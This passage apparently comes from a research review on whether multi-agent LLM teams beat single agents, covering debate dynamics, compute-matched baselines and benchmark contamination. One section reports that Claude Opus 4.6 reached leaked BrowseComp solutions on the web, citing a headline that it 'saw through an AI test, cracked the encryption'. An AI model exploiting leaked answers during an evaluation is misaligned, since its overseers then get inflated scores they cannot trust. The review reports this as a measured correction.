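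This changes the prediction for memorised items. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares a constant chance of switching with two alternatives, in which the chance depends on the share of agents who hold the opposite view or on the square of that share. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after a single round under each of the three rules, with a maximum chance of 0.3 of correcting a wrong agent and 0.1 of misleading a right one.

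| Chance of switching | 20% correct at the start | 50% correct | 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +22.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Proportional to the share who disagree | +3.2 | +5.0 | +1.0 |
| Proportional to the square of that share | −0.3 | +2.5 | +1.3 |

Only constant switching predicts that debate will lower accuracy when initial accuracy is 95%. If an item is firmly memorised, almost every agent starts with the right answer, so few agents argue against it. The rare agent that gets it wrong sees that nearly all the others disagree and will probably correct itself. Under the squared rule, debate lowers accuracy only when fewer than a quarter of the agents start with the right answer.

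Agents that share one model often have no disagreement to resolve. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately before any debate, and all five agreed on 79% of them. The paper also compares debate with a condition in which agents reflect on their own answers without debating. On the disputed questions, it classed only 3,277 of 5,200 individual answers as stable under self-reflection. The fact that an agent changed its answer during a debate is therefore not enough to show that another agent caused the change.

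Such changes can produce a conformity threshold even when agents ignore one another. Suppose every agent answers again in each round, with a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and 50% on the other half. Average accuracy stays at 70%. But about 57% of wrong answers become right in the next round and 24% of right ones become wrong, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.57/(0.57 + 0.24), or 70%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that independent answers always give a threshold equal to the average accuracy. Measuring the influence of messages therefore requires a control group of agents that answer again without reading any messages.

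Wynn and colleagues' results for teams whose agents all use the same model offer a rough check on the threshold. Three agents debated for two rounds, and the researchers compared the agents' votes before and after. Each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

| Model | Benchmark | One agent | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
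| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 82.6% | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 57.0% | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 55.6% | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 76.4% | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | 41.6% | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 34.0% | 33.6% | 24.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 34.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% |

Debate often lowered the accuracy of the vote, but the losses weren't larger where the starting accuracy was higher. GPT-4o-mini lost nothing on GSM8K, where its accuracy was already close to the ceiling, and the largest loss occurred at the lowest starting accuracy. This is only weak evidence against constant rates, because the benchmarks differ in more than difficulty and many of the changes are within the margin of error. The study also didn't separate memorised items from others, so it can't show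 directly whether debate erased any memorised answers.

If debate erases correctly recalled answers, it probably does so mainly on items that the model recalls only some of the time. When five agents each have an independent 95% chance of recalling the answer to a two-option item, wrong agents form the initial majority in about one debate in 900. At 70%, this happens in about one debate in six, and the agents that recalled the right answer may then switch to the wrong one.

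## What else could make a single agent look strong?

A single-agent baseline could be strong even if the model never saw the test in training. Teams may have won earlier comparisons only because they used more computation. Agents that all read the same question may also have little new information to share, and a capable model leaves a team few mistakes to correct. If any of these explanations fully accounts for the baseline's strength, the multi-agent gain should be about the same on exposed and unexposed items of equal difficulty. Contamination that favours the single agent should instead make the gain larger on unexposed items.

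### Several samples without a discussion

In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared debate with a vote over the same number of responses. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the problems with one response. Debate with nine responses per problem solved 83.0%, which was better than one response but worse than a vote over nine separate responses, which solved 88.2%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits such a gain into two parts, using results from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) for 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Five agents answered separately and then debated. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a vote over the five opening answers 74.7% and the debate 71.5%. In percentage points, calculated before rounding,

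debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

4.5 = 7.6 − 3.1

The vote scores higher than the debate, and it needs less computation because it uses answers that the agents wrote before they debated. If a paper reported only the single run and the debate, the 4.5-point gain would appear to come from the discussion.

A vote that uses no more computation than a debate is therefore enough to rule out a gain from discussion. To establish a gain, the vote needs at least as much computation as the debate, and counting calls understates how much that is, because agents also read one another's messages. For K agents and T rounds, in which each agent reads the others' latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of separate samples that would use the same number of tokens:

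k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the reply's share of the tokens in one sample. Suppose the prompt for Henry's bike problem has 100 tokens and each reply has 300, so r is 0.75. A debate with three agents and two rounds takes six calls but uses as many tokens as 10.5 samples, so if it beat a vote over six samples, that would not show that the discussion helped.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's November 2026 audit covers 516 multi-agent configurations in nine studies. On average, the teams scored 4.2 points below single-agent baselines that had several samples or a matched budget. In 123 cases, a team beat a single greedy answer and the study also reported a sampled baseline. The team failed to beat that sampled baseline in 53 of them. Most of those 53 wins over the greedy answer were already doubtful, since only about 15 were larger than chance would readily produce.

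Unequal computation can't explain why some teams also lose to a single greedy answer, because the teams generally used far more computation, which should help them. Teams averaged 3.2 points below the greedy answer, but one study supplied 180 of the 358 comparisons, and weighting the five relevant studies equally reduces the deficit to about one point. Either something harmed the losing teams, such as correct agents giving in to wrong ones (the process behind the conformity threshold), or something such as contamination helped the single answer more than it helped the teams.

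Six of the nine studies, including *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), are sceptical audits, so the nine are not a random sample of the field. The results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. One method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in its developers' own paper but 2.4 points behind in a later audit. The average of −4.2 points across these studies therefore can't predict how a new team will do.

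If extra sampling made the single agent look strong, a vote over its samples should still match or beat the team on unexposed items when both use the same amount of computation. Extra sampling is not the explanation if the team beats the vote only on unexposed items that are as difficult as the exposed ones.

### An equal allowance for thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela capped only the thinking tokens, so prompts and final answers didn't count toward the limit. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one line of reasoning, while the agents in a team had to share it. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, one agent worked on each step in turn, and another agent assembled the answer.

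The table gives average accuracy over four models and two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average of the three systems, although debate nearly matched it at the largest budgets.

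The cap sets the maximum number of thinking tokens, but a system can use fewer. With a cap of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the single agent running on Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,462 thinking tokens and got 27.1% right. The debate used 4,465, about three times as many, and got 24.4% right.

A single agent can look strong because teams can lose track of the question or drop a correct result. Tran and Kiela compared the errors of a single agent and a sequential team, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash, on MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000 tokens. The single agent alone was right on 124 questions, and the team alone was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the team had written the correct answer in its reasoning but gave a different one. On the 72, the team usually benefited from considering more possibilities. The correct answer appeared in its reasoning in 42% of those cases, compared with 12.5% for the single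 agent.

Losses of this kind should be just as common on unexposed questions. Tran and Kiela reworded the old questions but didn't test new ones. With Qwen3, swapping a few stock phrases lowered the single agent's accuracy from 26.0% to 24.9% and the sequential team's from 22.9% to 20.4%. If the single agent had depended more on remembered wording, it should have lost more than the team.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash completely rewrote the questions, its single-agent accuracy rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. Tran and Kiela take the contrast between the two kinds of rewording as a sign that the models had memorised the original questions. That is hard to accept, because removing a memorised cue should lower accuracy. The rewrite may have made the questions clearer.

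### What agents with the same prompt can tell one another

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the data-processing inequality, a theorem about information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has to work with, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Turning C into messages can lose information about the answer but can't create any.

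The same holds for accuracy. Suppose some rule finds the right answer from the messages 80% of the time. An agent that has C could write the same messages itself and apply the rule, so it could also be right 80% of the time. It might do better by using details that the messages leave out.

Like Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof about shared evidence, this argument assumes ideal use of the information. Whether 391 is prime follows from the number itself, so the message "391 = 17 × 23" adds no information in this technical sense, but it would still help an agent that hadn't found the factors. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a debate or a vote makes better use of the same computation.

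In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored an estimated 1.5 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate. A mixture-of-agents system, in which a model reads several answers and writes a final one, scored 7.2 points below voting.

A team may outperform a single agent that can no longer use its own reasoning properly. To test this, Tran and Kiela corrupted the reasoning that Qwen3 wrote before answering. The single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the team was clearly better when 70% were replaced.

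Agents can also add information when each has evidence that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a task with four candidates in which all five agents had the same four clues, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each agent also had two of six further clues, which favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate in 18.2% of cases. A vote over 30 separate answers used nearly as many tokens but found it in only 1.0%.

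Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and one agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. The debate failed at least partly because the agents kept information to themselves. All five mentioned every private clue they had in only 6% of cases. Discussion can help when the evidence is split, but this model could not take advantage of that.

On GSM8K and MMLU, every agent sees the complete question. If teams add so little on these benchmarks because their agents share the same information, they should add equally little on new questions of the same kind. They should help more on tasks that divide the evidence among agents, whether or not the model has seen those tasks before.

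### One agent in every role

If all the agents are copies of one model, a single agent can play each of them in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes how to do this in one conversation. At each step, the agent receives the instructions for the next role, such as writing or reviewing a program, and adds its reply to the conversation. It also runs any tools the role requires.

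The paper proves that this procedure can produce exactly the same range of conversations, with the same probabilities, as a team of separate copies. The proof has three conditions:

- Tools always return the same result for the same input.
- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible conversation and the tools' results.
- The model either decodes without randomness or uses the same random draws in both versions.

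Under these conditions, both versions send the same text to the same model at every step, so the replies can't differ systematically. The single agent usually takes less compute because it can reuse the model's stored calculations for text it has already processed.

In experiments that mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a single agent performed about as well as teams built from the same model. This agent didn't match the proof exactly, because it saw all the earlier conversation, whereas separate agents may see only part of it. The similar scores therefore don't follow from the theorem alone.

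This single agent follows the team's plan and calls the model several times, so its success doesn't explain why one plain chain of thought sometimes beats a team. Its success does suggest that dividing the work matters more than having separate agents. Where the proof's conditions hold, the single agent and the team must have the same expected accuracy on every item, exposed or not. The experiments can't confirm this for unexposed items, because they relied heavily on well-known benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

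### Do gains run out at 45% accuracy?

Kim and colleagues tried to find the baseline accuracy at which adding agents stops helping. They tested a single agent and four team designs with up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. The benchmarks used tasks such as browsing the web or fixing software, in which the agents had to use tools and respond to the results.

They then fitted a regression that predicts a system's score from 19 terms, including the number of agents and the single agent's accuracy on the task. Two of the terms determine where the gain runs out:

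0.040 × agents − 0.236 × agents × baseline

The regression measures the baseline in standard deviations from its average, and uses a similar scale for the logarithm of the number of agents. The two terms cancel when the baseline is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to an accuracy of about 45%. Adding agents should help below that accuracy and hurt above it.

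The benchmark averages fit this rule only roughly.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best of the four teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |
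| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |

The predicted direction is right for five of the six benchmarks, but Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent have almost the same baseline and very different gains. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how the tasks are structured. Several agents can research different parts of a financial question at once, while crafting an object in Minecraft requires steps in a fixed order.

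The threshold is very uncertain. The coefficient of 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were known exactly, the threshold could lie from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average baseline to about 0.7 above it.

The evidence that the gain shrinks as the baseline rises is also weaker than it first appears. The coefficient of −0.236 has a p-value of 0.004 if the 260 configurations are treated as independent, but many of them share a benchmark, and allowing for this raises the p-value to 0.105. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004 that does allow for shared benchmarks. However, that p-value is for the baseline's own coefficient, which shows only that systems score higher on tasks where the single agent also scores higher.

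They also report that the 45% rule gave the right direction in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Each pairing had only 20 tasks, and the comparison used the best of the four teams, which makes a gain more likely to appear by luck. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), Yang and Shi simulated a check of this size and got 15 correct predictions in 4% of runs when saturation was real and in 1% when it wasn't. The reported result is therefore only modest evidence for saturation.

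Contamination could itself push a baseline past such a threshold. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark and memorised answers raise its score to 50%. Anyone following the rule would then decide against a team, although a team might help on new problems of the same difficulty. This may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, where the average baseline was about seven points above the threshold. OpenAI found that several models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks, though most of those models were not ones that Kim and colleagues used.

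Saturation is harder to separate from contamination than the other explanations are. If memorization has inflated the baseline, the single agent will be less accurate on unexposed items, and both explanations then predict a larger gain there. A better test would compare exposed and unexposed items on which the single agent is equally accurate. If accuracy alone determines the gain, the gain should be the same on both.

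### A downward slope without saturation

A chart of gains against baselines tends to slope downwards even if teams help equally on every benchmark. The gain is the team's score minus the baseline, so a lucky baseline score also lowers the gain. Suppose the single agent and the team would both average 50% over many runs on each of two benchmarks. By luck, the single agent scores 60% on one and 40% on the other, while the team scores 50% on both. The gains are −10 and +10 points, so teamwork seems to help only where the baseline is weak.

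Yang and Shi calculate how large this effect is. Let β be the true slope, the change in the gain for each point of true single-agent accuracy. With many benchmarks and independent measurement errors, the slope on the chart approaches

λβ − (1 − λ)

where λ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that comes from real differences. If β is zero, the slope is −(1 − λ), which is negative whenever the measurements contain any error.

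With 20 tasks per benchmark, a baseline near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. If the true baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points, λ is about 0.44 and the expected slope is −0.56. A measured baseline 10 points higher would then seem to reduce the gain by 5.6 points, even though the true gain is the same at every baseline. The bias is smaller when both systems run on the same tasks and their scores tend to err in the same direction.

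Kim and colleagues' regression predicts scores instead of gains, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly. The regression may have a related problem, because the single agent's measured accuracy is both a predictor and one of the scores being predicted. In any case, the bias requires only measurement error, so it would appear on unexposed items too.

Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring a model's capability on different tasks from those used to calculate the gain. They tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline, retail or telecom customer under a written policy. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and a policy adviser. The token limit for all the text the team wrote was four times the single agent's 75th-percentile use.

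Thirteen pairings of a model and a type of customer service passed the basic technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other. In the main analysis, which used 12 of the 13 pairings, the average loss was 28 points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. The two pairings with baselines clearly below 45% are the most informative, because the rule predicts a gain only for them. The team lost by 13 and 22 points in these two. Without a token limit, one of these losses shrank to 10 points. The other disappeared, but only when the team used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically used.

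Yang and Shi couldn't determine whether the gain falls as models improve, because the estimated slope was −0.41 with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68. The team was also poorly designed. Its orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about 25% of its orders for changes exactly as written, far below the 90% that Yang and Shi had required in advance. They built a partial fix but didn't repeat the full experiment. Their results count against this particular team, and they also show that a single agent can look strong because the team it is compared with works poorly. A faulty team should do just as badly on unexposed tasks.

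### Teams that come out ahead

Some multi-agent systems do beat single agents at similar computation. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), by Wunderlich and colleagues, compared methods over a range of computation budgets, using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi read the paper's curves of accuracy against computation as showing that debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. He did not match the systems' results question by question, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so advantages this small are uncertain.

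Even so, the results differ from those of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, in which the same two methods scored lower than voting on MMLU-Pro. His model, Llama 3.1 8B, belongs to the same family, so the two models were probably trained on similar data, and a difference in exposure is not the obvious explanation. The larger model may still have memorised more of that data, and it may also be better at picking the right answer from several.

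In Tran and Kiela's experiment, debate also beat the plain single agent at all six thinking-token caps with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5% at that cap. Gemini's thinking budget is a guide rather than a strict limit, so the two systems may have used different numbers of thinking tokens.

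The choice of model can even reverse the result. *WybeCoder* (2026) studies programs that come with a proof of correctness. It compares a single agent working step by step with a team that divides each problem into smaller goals. The team clearly won when both ran on Gemini 3, but the single agent won with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. The single agent was especially efficient at small budgets, while the team kept improving some larger programs over hundreds of calls.

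The largest gain is on Finance Agent, where Kim and colleagues' best team scored 28 points above the single agent. In that team, one agent studied company filings, another studied regulation and news, and a third studied the effects on the business. An orchestrator then combined their findings. Kim and colleagues report equal average reasoning budgets, but across all six benchmarks, teams of this design took 27.7 turns per task, while the single agent took 7.2. Extra computation may therefore account for part of the gain. If the rest comes from dividing up the research, it should also appear on financial questions written after the model's training data ended.

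## What happens to the comparison when the material is new?

To find out whether the multi-agent gain is larger on material the model hasn't seen, researchers need a crossed design, which runs both systems on both exposed and unexposed items. Every study in this section leaves out at least one of the four resulting scores or changes something else along with the exposure, but several come close enough to be informative.

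### Medical questions that most models got wrong

In *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) selected 862 hard questions from eight published medical datasets, considering only questions that fewer than half of a pool of ten models answered correctly. To check for memorisation, they had models complete half-finished questions, much as Wu and colleagues did. The completions matched the real wording less closely for the selected questions than for the full datasets. The match was weakest for OpenAI's models, while some open models reproduced MMLU questions almost letter for letter. The researchers therefore compared single agents and teams on OpenAI's models only.

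These questions are old, though the models seem less able to reproduce their wording. A model may still have memorized an answer without the wording.

Of 862 questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini answered 27.8% correctly with a plain prompt, 32.7% when asked for a chain of thought, and 35.1% in MDAgents, a multi-agent system that adapts how it works to the difficulty of the question. The multi-agent gain is 7.3 points over the plain prompt but only 2.4 over chain of thought. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller gain is uncertain.

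The results for teams are less favourable with the other models. The table averages the benchmark's nine parts with equal weight, so its figures differ slightly from those above. MedAgents is another team whose members discuss the case.

| Model | Plain prompt | CoT | Vote over several CoTs | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.9% | 19.7% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
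| o3-mini | 28.0% | 33.0% | 32.3% | 32.4% | 35.2% |

Every team beat the plain prompt, but only MDAgents with o3-mini beat CoT. With o1-mini, both teams also scored below CoT, at 26.8% and 26.0% compared with 28.2%. A single chain of thought therefore outscored a discussion in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins, on questions that these models could not easily recite. That would be surprising if memorised questions were the main reason for CoT's strength.

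Teams didn't always lose. With GPT-4o, the best score, 29.8%, came from AFlow, a program that searches for a good way to organise several calls to the model.

To find out whether the gain had changed, we would also need the teams' scores on the full datasets, where memorisation is more likely. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o averages 67.2% there and o3-mini averages 71.8%. But Shao and colleagues ran the teams only on the hard questions, because running them on everything would have cost too much.

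### Why the selection lowers the baseline

Choosing questions that single models fail also lowers the single models' scores by construction. Suppose ten models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another, and we keep the questions that at most four of them get right. We would keep about 38% of the questions. On those, the models' average score in the selection round is

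(0 × 1 + 1 × 10 + 2 × 45 + 3 × 120 + 4 × 210) / (10 × 386) ≈ 34%

Here 1, 10, 45, 120 and 210 are the numbers of ways in which zero, one, two, three and four of the ten models can be right, and 386 is their sum. A team with no real advantage would score 50% on the same questions, because they were not selected for its failures, and so would appear to gain 16 points.

Running the single models again would remove the whole difference in this example, because their failures were bad luck, but only part of the difference with real questions. A model that fails a question once will probably fail it again with the same prompt, while a system with different prompts has a better chance of avoiding the error. The selection therefore puts the plain prompt at a greater disadvantage than CoT or a team.

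On the MMLU-Pro questions, o3-mini scored 15.0% with the plain prompt and 40.3% with CoT. The model reasons before answering with either prompt, so the instruction to reason is unlikely to have caused a 25-point jump. A difference in how the two prompts ask for the final answer could also have contributed.

The PubMedQA questions have three possible answers (yes, no or maybe), so guessing should get 33% right, but no method scored above 31.3%. GPT-4o scored 8.8% with a plain prompt, 11.3% with CoT and 20.7% in MDAgents. Models can score this far below chance when questions are chosen because models failed them, or when the answer keys are wrong. In either case, a method can raise the score just by making the model abandon its usual answer. For o3-mini, the PubMedQA questions account for about a quarter of MDAgents' lead over CoT.

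Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may be circular. They point to the variety of models in the pool and to four medical students, who judged that the selected questions needed more reasoning steps. This evidence supports the claim that the questions are hard, but it doesn't remove the selection's effect on the baseline.

The filter also discards questions whose answers most of the models have memorised, because most of them get those questions right. Moving from the full datasets to the hard questions therefore reduces exposure, raises difficulty and lowers the baseline. Even with all four scores, a reader could not tell which of these changes had caused a larger gain on the hard questions.

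### Problems that a program wrote

Generated problems avoid this selection. For *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that produced 588 test problems about share trading. Each prompt contains 30 days of real prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. In one problem, three investors have sold Nvidia shares that they still have to buy, and the model must work out which of them could have bought the shares earliest and been left with an overall profit of at least 1%. The program picks the trades at random and calculates the answer from the trades and prices, so a model can't have seen the problem in training.

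The researchers tested six systems that design their own teams. In DyLAN, for instance, a model ranks the agents and keeps the most useful ones for later rounds. The baseline was a majority vote over five chains of thought. The table shows the results with GPT-5 on the new problems and on four public benchmarks. HLE-Maths contains very advanced mathematics questions, SWE-bench Lite comes from the same collection of software repairs as SWE-bench Verified, and BrowseComp-Plus asks research questions about a fixed set of documents. The averages weight the six systems equally.

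| Benchmark | One CoT | Vote over five | Average of six teams | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.1% | 87.4% | 85.2% | 87.0% |
| HLE-Maths | 29.9% | 33.9% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 43.9% | 57.1% | 40.4% | 56.0% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.3% | 83.9% | 75.1% | 81.6% |
| Generated finance problems | 48.5% | 57.0% | 48.3% | 63.0% |

New material didn't help the average team catch up with the vote, which it trailed by 8.7 points on the generated problems and by 6.5 points on the public benchmarks taken together. But the best team's lead was six points on the generated problems, larger than on any of the public benchmarks. On the generated problems, no automatic team using GPT-4o significantly outperformed the vote, but DyLAN beat it by 6.6 points using the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

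Picking the best of six teams favours the teams, as in Kim and colleagues' check of the 45% rule. But Jwalapuram and colleagues also report the best score they observed for CoT and for the vote, which favours the baselines. If they measured a baseline six times, the highest score would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The winning teams also used between 1.9 and 5 times as much computation as the vote over five, which may explain part of their lead.

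Two rows of the table allow a rough check on saturation. The vote scored 57% on both SWE-bench Lite and the finance problems, so saturation alone should produce similar gains on both. The average team lost 16.7 points on SWE-bench Lite and 8.7 on the finance problems, and the best team also did better on the finance problems. If GPT-5 has seen more of SWE-bench Lite, contamination favouring the single agent would produce this pattern. But repairing software has little in common with comparing trades, and the researchers designed the finance problems to be easy to split among agents, which could explain the difference without any contamination.

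Exposure is also less likely to have a large effect because of how these teams work. DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and in more than 90% with GPT-5. Half of AFlow's 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. If a team is effectively taking a vote, memorised answers should help it about as much as they help ordinary voting.

Jwalapuram and colleagues also designed a team of agents by hand for the finance problems. One agent interprets the problem, and others find the relevant prices and trades and do the calculations for each investor. Ordinary program code passes the work between the agents and makes the final comparison. With GPT-5, this team solved 96.5% of the problems, nearly 40 points more than the vote, and cost $555, compared with $478 for the vote. The team gained ten points with GPT-OSS-120B but almost nothing with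 GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in retrieval and calculation.

This is the largest multi-agent gain in any of these studies, and the model had never seen the problems. But people had worked out the solution procedure in advance and code carried out part of it, while the vote had neither advantage. The earlier result about a single agent playing every role suggests that one model following the same steps with the same code might do just as well. There is also no hand-designed team for the public benchmarks, so we can't tell whether a similar effort would have helped on familiar questions.

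### Solutions that turn up during the test

BrowseComp-Plus keeps its documents fixed. The original BrowseComp has systems search the live web for information that is hard to find, and the web may also contain solutions to the test. A system can then benefit from leaked material that wasn't in the model's training data.

In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic corrected the model's BrowseComp scores after an improved check for unintended solutions. The check flagged three problems for the single agent and 11 for the multi-agent system. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the benchmark has 1,266 problems, so the rates are 0.24% and 0.87%.

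| System | Flagged problems | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 (0.24%) | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Multi-agent system | 11 (0.87%) | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Here the leaks occurred more often in the team's runs. A likely reason is that several agents read more of the web than one does, so they have more chances to come across a solution. But fourteen cases are too few to establish the difference firmly. The two counts also may not be fully comparable, because the single agent's three cases were additional ones that an earlier check had missed.

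The multi-agent team led the single agent by 2.84 points both before and after the correction, but Anthropic treated the two systems differently. It marked the single agent's three answers wrong without rerunning those problems. For the team, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, and the team still solved eight. If all 11 had been marked wrong, the team would have scored 85.94% and led by 2.2 points. Leaks of this kind can therefore favour a team, but here they account for less than a point of its lead.

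### Trading in a market the model remembers

Financial data can also separate old material from new, because every price has a date. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading systems built on GPT-4o, which they say was trained on data from before October 2023. Three of the systems (FinMem, FinAgent and QuantAgent) are single agents, and two (FinCON and TradingAgents) are teams. All five traded NASDAQ-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021 and in the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose by about the same amount in both periods, 13.79% and 13.35%.

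GPT-4o could have learned a lot about the first period during training. In a separate test on events from 2022 and early 2023, GPT-4o and two other models averaged more than 85% on questions such as what Nvidia's closing price was on a particular day. A model that can recall that a share went up can choose to buy it without any analysis.

The researchers measured total return and the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for risk:

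Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / volatility of the returns

They then calculated how much of each measure disappeared after the cutoff:

decay = (value before − value after) / value before

All five systems lost at least half of their returns. TradingAgents, one of the two teams, lost the smallest share, 50.18%, and FinMem, a single agent, lost the largest, 71.85%. The Sharpe ratio fell most for the other team, FinCON, at 62.23%, and least for QuantAgent, a single agent, at 51.48%. TradingAgents was in between at 55.68%. Whether teams lost less than single agents therefore depends on the measure and on the team.

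A smaller decay for the team wouldn't show that contamination had been hiding the benefit of teamwork, because the multi-agent gain depends on the difference between the scores, not on the percentage by which each falls. Suppose a single agent's return falls from 60% to 24%, and a team's from 80% to 40%. The team has the smaller decay, 50% compared with 60%, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 16. If contamination had been hiding the benefit of teamwork, we would expect the lead to grow.

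The study has only one period on each side of the cutoff, so a strategy that happened to suit 2021 better than 2024 would also show decay. A similar rise in the index doesn't mean the same kinds of shares rose or prices were equally volatile. The systems also differ in their tools, memory and prompts, and no system appears in both a single-agent and a multi-agent version.

A second experiment gives more support to the idea that teams rely less on memory. Li and colleagues altered the information the systems received at 300 points between January 2022 and June 2023, for example by removing a piece of news or replacing past prices with random ones. They counted how often each system's prediction stayed the same. A system that recalls what happened to a share should change its prediction less often.

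| System | Type | Predictions that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| FinMem | single agent | 82.1% |
| QuantAgent | single agent | 77.9% |
| FinAgent | single agent | 72.5% |
| FinCON | team | 71.4% |
| TradingAgents | team | 69.0% |

The two teams have the lowest figures, as we would expect if working in a team disturbs recall. But FinCON is only about one point below FinAgent, and each figure has a standard error of two to three points. A prediction can also stay the same for good reasons, such as other evidence that supports it, or change because a system is erratic. A team draws more random samples than a single agent, so its predictions might vary more even on unchanged inputs. Repeating the unaltered cases would have shown how much the predictions vary on their own.

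### Tables from before and after the cutoff

The study closest to a crossed design is about predicting outcomes from tables of data, such as which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026) used five well-known tables that GPT-4o had probably seen in training and six that they describe as newer than its training data. Their system has four GPT-4o agents. One describes the table's columns, another suggests useful combinations of them, and a third can fetch similar rows whose outcomes are known. The fourth reasons step by step and makes the prediction.

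The comparison includes AutoGluon, which trains conventional statistical models on each table's rows, and two simpler language-model methods. TABLET gives a model a description of the table and instructions, and TabLLM is a model trained on many tabular problems. The results below are averages of the reported AUC, the same measure as the contamination detectors' AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

| System | Five old tables | Six new tables | Change |
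|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 0.896 | 0.875 | −0.020 |
| Team with fetched examples | 0.915 | 0.796 | −0.119 |
| Team without examples | 0.867 | 0.720 | −0.147 |
| TABLET | 0.829 | 0.634 | −0.195 |
| TabLLM | 0.683 | 0.699 | +0.016 |

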